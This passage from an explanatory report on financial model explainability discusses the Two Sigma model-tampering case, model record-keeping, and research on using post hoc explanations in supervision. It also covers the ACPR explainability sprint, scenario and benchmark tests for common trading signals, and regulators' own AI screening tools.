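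Anyone could have worked out how much the trade might lose without understanding the forecast. A 1.4% fall on $1.5 billion is $21 million. If the index follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 1% a day, it falls 1.4% below its starting level at some point on about 16% of days. With a standard deviation of 1.5%, which is closer to conditions in that turbulent month, the figure is about 35%. A simple test of the stop-loss on past prices would have shown both sides that such a loss was not a remote possibility.

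Explanations would matter more if a client argued that the forecast itself resulted from negligence. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* cites a 2025 paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales on how opaque AI complicates reliance, causation and liability. To prove causation, a client might need to show that a particular defect produced the order. Rerunning the saved model with the defect corrected would usually be stronger evidence than an attribution, because it shows whether the order would have changed.

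### Two Sigma

In the Two Sigma case, someone changed the models themselves. The SEC's order of 16 January 2025 found that staff at the New York hedge-fund manager had identified weaknesses in its investment models by March 2019. One was that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model settings and could change them without approval. Two Sigma did not address the problem until August 2023.

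FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports the SEC's allegation that Jian Wu, a model developer, used that access to secretly manipulate at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay. The first alleged change came 32 months after the firm knew of the weakness. In September 2025 prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025). They allege that once the firm discovered the scheme, he altered the settings again to hide what he had done.

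The changes caused some of Two Sigma's clients to earn about $165 million less than they otherwise would have, while others gained more than $400 million. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC faulted it for lacking adequate written policies and for failing to supervise the developer. It also found that the firm's agreements with departing staff broke whistleblower rules.

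The altered settings were meant to stop new models from duplicating the forecasts of existing ones. In a simplified version, let c be what the existing models already predict and u be the new information that a model adds. The model's forecast is

u + (1 − k)c

At the approved setting of k = 1, the forecast contains only the new information, u. If someone changes k to 0, the forecast becomes u + c, where c is the component shared with the existing models. When u and c are independent and have equal variance, this change raises the correlation between the new model's forecasts and the existing ones from 0 to 0.71.

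An attribution would describe the altered model correctly, and might look reassuring if c depended on familiar inputs such as momentum. Comparing attributions from before and after the change could have raised suspicion, because the inputs behind c would suddenly have gained importance. Comparing the setting with its approved value is simpler and gives a definite answer, and an access log would also show who changed it. Requiring a second person's approval would have been better still, because it would have stopped an unauthorised change before it affected any trades.

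Two Sigma's own staff had found the weakness years earlier, so better detection would not have been enough; someone with authority had to fix it. In Britain, an inquiry into whether a senior manager took reasonable steps would naturally begin with a record of the 2019 warning.

### Explanation logs and version records

Some replies to the FSB's consultation argue for keeping this kind of evidence. *Response to Consultation*, from the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER, distinguishes explainability from "reconstructibility", a firm's ability to recover the chain linking the data, model, decision, human oversight and accountable person. Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* proposes that firms also keep evidence of why relying on a particular output was justified at the time. These replies are not FSB policy, but the distinction between explainability and reconstructibility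 fits both cases well.

A firm that saves the model's inputs, weights and code can recompute a forecast later and attribute it against any baseline. It cannot reconstruct the model and inputs from a saved attribution, because many different models and inputs could have produced the same one. The weights and inputs need little storage. At four bytes per number, ten networks with 5,857 weights each take up about 0.23 megabytes, and 161 inputs for 5,000 companies take up about 3.2 megabytes a month, or less than 300 megabytes over seven years.

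| What someone needs to establish | Saved explanations | Version, access and test records |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved the forecast | Yes, if faithful | Yes, by recomputing the attribution |
| Which model produced it | Only if labelled | Yes |
| Who changed a setting, and who approved it | No | Yes |
| What the analyst saw before the trade | Yes, if the log records what was displayed | Not usually |
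| What the firm told the client | No | No; this needs contracts and correspondence |

Saved explanations are useful evidence of what people knew. If the analyst's screen showed the share count as the largest influence on the forecast, and the analyst recommended the share without checking that count, a client or employer could use the saved explanation to argue that the analyst lacked a reasonable basis. A chart recomputed after the loss could not prove that the analyst had seen the warning.

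The records must also be outside the control of the people whose work they document. A developer who can alter both a model and its history can make an unapproved version look approved. Storing each approved version where developers can read but not change it would prevent this, as long as someone compares the stored copy with the version used for trading.

A firm that uses an outside supplier's language model usually cannot save the weights, and the supplier may withdraw the version before a dispute begins. The firm therefore has to keep the prompt, the news it supplied, the output, the model's version and the time of the request. These records show what the model produced, but if the version has been withdrawn, nobody can test whether a different headline would have changed the trade.

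## Whether supervisors can check a model through its explanations

A supervisor usually examines a model before anything has gone wrong and relies largely on documents the firm has prepared. The supervisor also has much less time than investigators have after a loss, when they can spend months on a single trade. If two specialists have three weeks to review a firm's 30 models, each model gets one day of one person's time.

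An analyst who explores a network for their own use wants to find its faults, because a hidden fault costs money. The firm wants to find them too, but when it deals with a supervisor it also wants approval, a low risk rating and few further questions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc explanations are useful for debugging and research, where everyone has the same goal, but unsuitable where interests conflict.

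Their main reason is that explanations are ambiguous, since the result depends on the method, settings and reference data the provider chooses. In one experiment, they trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP charts differed even for a case where both made the same prediction. In another experiment, the SHAP charts of a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

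A firm can pick the most flattering of several defensible explanations without telling the supervisor anything false. Firms can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the firm's explanations and test the model directly. An examiner has to query the model anyway to check that an explanation matches it, and can use the same access to look for the suspected problem. This is good advice when the examiner knows what to test for. Otherwise, an attribution may help the examiner decide which of the 161 inputs to test first, provided that the examiner, rather than the firm, calculates it and chooses the baseline.

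The argument is also weaker for supervisors than for loan applicants, on whom Bordt and colleagues focus. They point out that people have more reason to explain themselves truthfully in a long relationship than in a single exchange. A supervisor deals with the same firm for years and can penalise it for a misleading account. Some firms volunteer for scrutiny. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* discusses the FCA's AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. These firms have good reason to be candid, but a firm with something to hide is unlikely to join.

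### What to demand from a firm

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out what a supervisor should demand if it cannot read a firm's model but can compute a simple summary of it. The summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. The supervisor moves first and sets the coefficients that this regression must have. The firm then builds the model it likes best among those that comply, and the result is

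f(x) = b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + r(x)

The supervisor controls the b's. The firm controls r, the part of its model that the summary leaves out.

The same logic applies to a bank that forecasts volatility to set its trading limits. The bank may prefer low forecasts, because they allow larger positions. Let V be +1 for a share that has been volatile lately and C be +1 for a share that hedge funds hold heavily; each is −1 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common. The bank's preferred forecast, in per cent a year, is 20 + 4V − C + 2VC. The C term is negative because heavily held shares are calmer in normal times. The supervisor prefers 20 + 4V + 2C + 2VC, because the funds may all sell at once in a crisis.

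If the supervisor can follow only one variable, it has these options:

| What the supervisor demands | Forecast the bank then uses | Average squared gap from the supervisor's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 + 4V − C + 2VC | 9 |
| A simple model, using V only | 20 + 4V | 8 |
| Any model, with a general explanation (V) | 20 + 4V − C + 2VC | 9 |
| Any model, with a targeted explanation (C) | 20 + 4V + 2C + 2VC | 0 |

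The general explanation uses V because V accounts for most of the variation in the bank's forecasts. This doesn't help here because the bank and the supervisor already agree about V. The simple model does slightly better because it stops the bank from treating crowded shares as calm, but it also discards the useful joint effect. The targeted explanation uses the variable they disagree about, and the bank can keep everything else.

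Blattner and colleagues prove a general condition. Allowing a complex model with an explanation is better for the supervisor than requiring a simple model if

min E[(f_firm − f_supervisor − summary)²] < min E[(f_supervisor − simple model)²]

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the supervisor's ideal forecast that a simple model misses. With V as the only variable, the left side is 9 and the right side is 8. If the bank ignored C instead of counting it as a sign of calm, the left side would fall to 4, and the complex model would be the better choice even with the wrong explanation.

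A simple model can also create a conflict between the bank and the supervisor. If both want accurate forecasts, but the bank cares mostly about large companies and the supervisor about small ones, a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy both. A simple model will have to be less accurate for some companies, and the bank and the supervisor will disagree about which ones.

### The test on credit cards

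Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used boosted trees and 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years. The explanations and the simple models used five variables each.

In one test, the supervisor wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants. In the other, the supervisor cared only about accuracy in a bad economy, which the lender weighted at 20%. To represent the bad economy, Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for a credit card, and assumed they would all default in bad times and repay in good times.

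| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Squared error, bad economy | Squared error, good economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no requirement | 4.5 | 0.178 | 0.093 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.196 | 0.104 |
| Simple, chosen by the supervisor | 1.0 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.156 | 0.123 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.156 | 0.125 |

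Both kinds of explanation met the supervisor's goals better than either simple model did. Targeting closed the gap in approval rates but made almost no difference in the bad economy, because the variables that predict default in general also identify many of the people who would default in a downturn. In that test, the requirement raised the lender's error in a good economy by about a third.

The simple models were also very restricted. In the approval test, the lender's five-variable regression had an error of 0.110. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, close to the boosted trees' 0.093, so most of the lost accuracy came from discarding 513 variables rather than from assuming linear relationships. Share returns seem to behave differently, since the network's advantage in Gu and colleagues' study came largely from interactions between variables.

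When checking market forecasts, a supervisor should first decide what it is worried about and then ask about that. A supervisor has no particular interest in whether a fund forecasts a return of 1.2% or 0.8%, so the theory fits a bank's volatility and risk forecasts much better. Even for these, the supervisor needs data on the bad outcome to choose the right variables. Such data is scarcer for market crises, which are few and differ from one another, than for credit, where files contain thousands of defaults.

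The theory also assumes that the supervisor chooses the summary and that it is computed correctly on the model the firm actually uses. These assumptions remove most of the firm's freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues, so the two papers conflict less than they appear. A SHAP chart that the firm selects for its own file doesn't meet the first assumption.

### Nine hidden credit models

In June and July 2021 the ACPR, the French authority that supervises banks and insurers, tested how much outsiders could learn about models whose internal workings they could not see. Four lenders (BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Crédit) supplied nine models that predicted loan defaults (ACPR, 2021). The models ranged from stacked logistic regressions to a neural network, and used between 7 and 322 inputs.

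*ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022) describes an exercise in which teams of professionals, researchers and students acted as examiners. They could send a borrower's details to a model and get back its estimate, and they had some realistic test data, but no code, weights or training data. The exercise had two two-day sessions, with about a dozen teams in each.

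The teams used many methods, most prominently SHAP, and could show which inputs mattered and how a prediction would change. But they found it "extremely difficult" to work out what kind of model they were querying. Some noticed odd behaviour, such as a predicted risk that stopped changing for loans longer than ten years. They suspected that the training data contained few such loans but could not prove it.

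One task, which came close to a real supervisory problem, involved two random forests that differed only in their training data. One bank had deliberately added extra cases of borrowers who defaulted without earlier payment problems to one model's data, so that model gave less importance to past problems. The teams could in principle have inferred this by comparing the two models' attributions, but the task proved too hard for the time available. A supervisor would face a similar problem with a network that forecasts returns if its developer had left 2008 out of the training data, but would normally have only one version to examine.

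The number of inputs affected how hard a model was to explain more than the type of model did. Dupont reports that random forests were sometimes as hard to explain as more complex models, and that explanations became less reliable and harder to follow as the number of inputs grew. A network with 161 inputs, many of which overlap, is therefore likely to be hard to explain reliably.

The results probably understate what a supervisor could do. The teams had only two days, and they lacked the training data and code that a supervisor can demand. But the ACPR did not ask them whether the models were accurate or sound, so the exercise does not show that their explanations would have exposed a bad model. Dupont's main practical advice is to give an audit team a variety of methods and let it change its approach as it learns about the model.

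### What supervisors ask banks for

For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering, but not trading. The paper lists ten kinds of information that could support an explanation, including the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data, the model's accuracy, the design process and the people accountable.

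The supervisors considered all ten items relevant for every use. The banks gave five sets of answers about what a supervisor would need, ranging from four items to all ten. Three of the five left out the reasons for a particular outcome, which is what most explanation methods provide. All five included the design rules and the development process.

Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors take explanation to cover the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model, while banks tend to think only of the model. This fits the cases of Tyndaris and Two Sigma, in which attributions would have answered few of the important questions. But a supervisor loses nothing by calling every item relevant, and the interviews did not test which items had ever helped a supervisor find a fault.

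The interviews also showed that banks were reluctant to develop complex models without knowing what supervisors would accept, while supervisors were waiting to see real models before deciding. One supervisor said that a bank had to run a new credit-risk model alongside the existing one for at least three years before approval. A similar trial of a return-forecasting model could reveal operational faults, but not much about the model's skill. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, three years of returns have an expected t-statistic of only 0.87.

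More recently, in *Project Noor*, the BIS Innovation Hub has been working with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA on a prototype that supervisors could themselves use to check the transparency, fairness and robustness of firms' models. If the supervisor runs the tool, the firm no longer chooses the explanation. As of August 2025 the project was still under way and had published no results. Its examples were mortgages, card limits and fraud alerts, not market forecasts.

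Supervisors also need staff who can use such tools. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that supervisors need enough technical literacy to challenge firms that build advanced models, but do not have to be able to build the models themselves. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise urge authorities to invest in training.

### Whether explanations can reveal a common signal

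A supervisor could also compare explanations across firms to see whether many models depend on the same signals. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models or data could lead firms to take correlated positions and react alike in a crisis. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that poorly explained models might add to systemic risk. In October 2025 the FSB reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and that their data were hard to compare. No authority appears to have published a comparison of attributions across trading firms.

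To make a useful comparison, a supervisor would need every firm to explain its forecasts for the same shares on the same date, with the same method and baseline, and to sort its inputs into the same families. The supervisor would also need to know the size of each firm's positions, since a shared signal matters little if only small funds trade on it.

Even then, the comparison could wrongly show models as different or as similar. If firms A and B get the same earnings-growth figures from different suppliers, their attributions may share no inputs even though their trades are identical. Grouping both inputs under "earnings" would fix this, but it would not help if B's model instead used recent price rises that followed the same good earnings. The supervisor would then see one earnings model and one momentum model.

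A supervisor can just as easily mistake opposite models for similar ones. If firm C buys shares that have risen and firm D buys shares that have fallen, both may report that momentum accounts for 100% of their model's importance, even though they trade against each other. Signed attributions would distinguish the two models, but many importance rankings, including permutation importance, have no sign.

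### Testing what firms would do

A scenario test avoids both mistakes because it compares decisions. The supervisor could send 20 firms the same invented market data, such as a sharp fall in share prices and a jump in bond yields, and ask what their models would trade. If 12 of the models would each sell €100 million of the same share, which normally trades €400 million a day, their combined sales would equal three days' normal volume. The supervisor would learn this without knowing why any of the models would sell.

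In a related exercise in 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe market shock. The exercise was not about AI, and the Bank relied on the firms' own staff to work out the responses. A test of forecasting models would have a similar weakness because the firm would run the model, and its managers might also override the model in a real crisis. The supervisor could check some answers against the firm's trades on past days when the data were similar.

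Benchmark portfolios need even less cooperation. A benchmark portfolio follows a simple known rule, such as buying the shares that have risen most over the past year. The supervisor can estimate how far each firm's daily returns follow several of these portfolios:

firm's return = a + b₁ × momentum + b₂ × value + … + e

If b₁ is large for 15 of 20 firms, most of them are exposed to momentum, whatever their attributions show. Nagel used a similar comparison to identify the strategy behind the 12,000-feature model.

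The remainder, e, may reveal a common signal that nobody has thought of. With 250 days of data, the remainders of two unrelated firms will usually have a correlation within about 0.12 of zero. But twenty firms form 190 pairs, so nine or ten pairs would fall outside that range by chance. A cluster of firms whose remainders all move together would be more convincing than any single pair.

An outsider can learn a lot about funds' trading from a benchmark. In August 2007, many quantitative share funds lost heavily within days, although the overall market moved fairly little. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who had no access to the funds' models, simulated a simple strategy that buys shares that have just done badly and sells those that have just done well. The simulated strategy lost almost 7% from 7 to 9 August and recovered most of that on the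 10th. From this indirect evidence, they inferred that one or more large funds had sold quickly and so pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held.

Order and position data are the most direct evidence of common trades. Investment firms in the EU have to report their transactions, and each report identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. A supervisor can therefore see which trades came from a particular algorithm without asking for an explanation. But each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms, so the reports do not show that two firms bought the same model from the same supplier. The reports also cover only past trades, whereas a scenario test can reveal that firms with different current holdings would all sell the same shares in the tested scenario.

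Explanations become more useful once such data have raised a specific suspicion. If 12 firms sell together whenever one supplier revises its earnings figures, the supervisor can ask each firm to rerun its model without that supplier's data. The result is a targeted explanation in Blattner and colleagues' sense, and the request leaves the firm little choice about how to answer.

### Supervisors' own AI tools

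Supervisors have begun to use AI to search such data. The chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission said in October that the agency is building AI to police futures markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on 4 December that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. The obstacles seem to be partly organisational. In November, Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) described the difficulty of combining agility with strong data and governance, and Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reported that the executive directors of ESMA and the EU's anti-money-laundering authority had also discussed obstacles.

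One tool has a published test, *Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026). The tool uses language models to compare capital rules with the prospectuses of bank bonds that are meant to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. It then ranks the possible differences for a supervisor to review. In anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, it found differences that later mattered in disputes over who had to bear the losses.

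Anonymising the documents may not have stopped the models from recalling those well-known disputes, since GPT-4o could identify companies from anonymised earnings calls. Still, a supervisor can check each result by comparing the clause with the rule. An alert that several funds may be trading on the same signal is much harder to check, and the supervisor would need a reason for the alert before confronting the firms.
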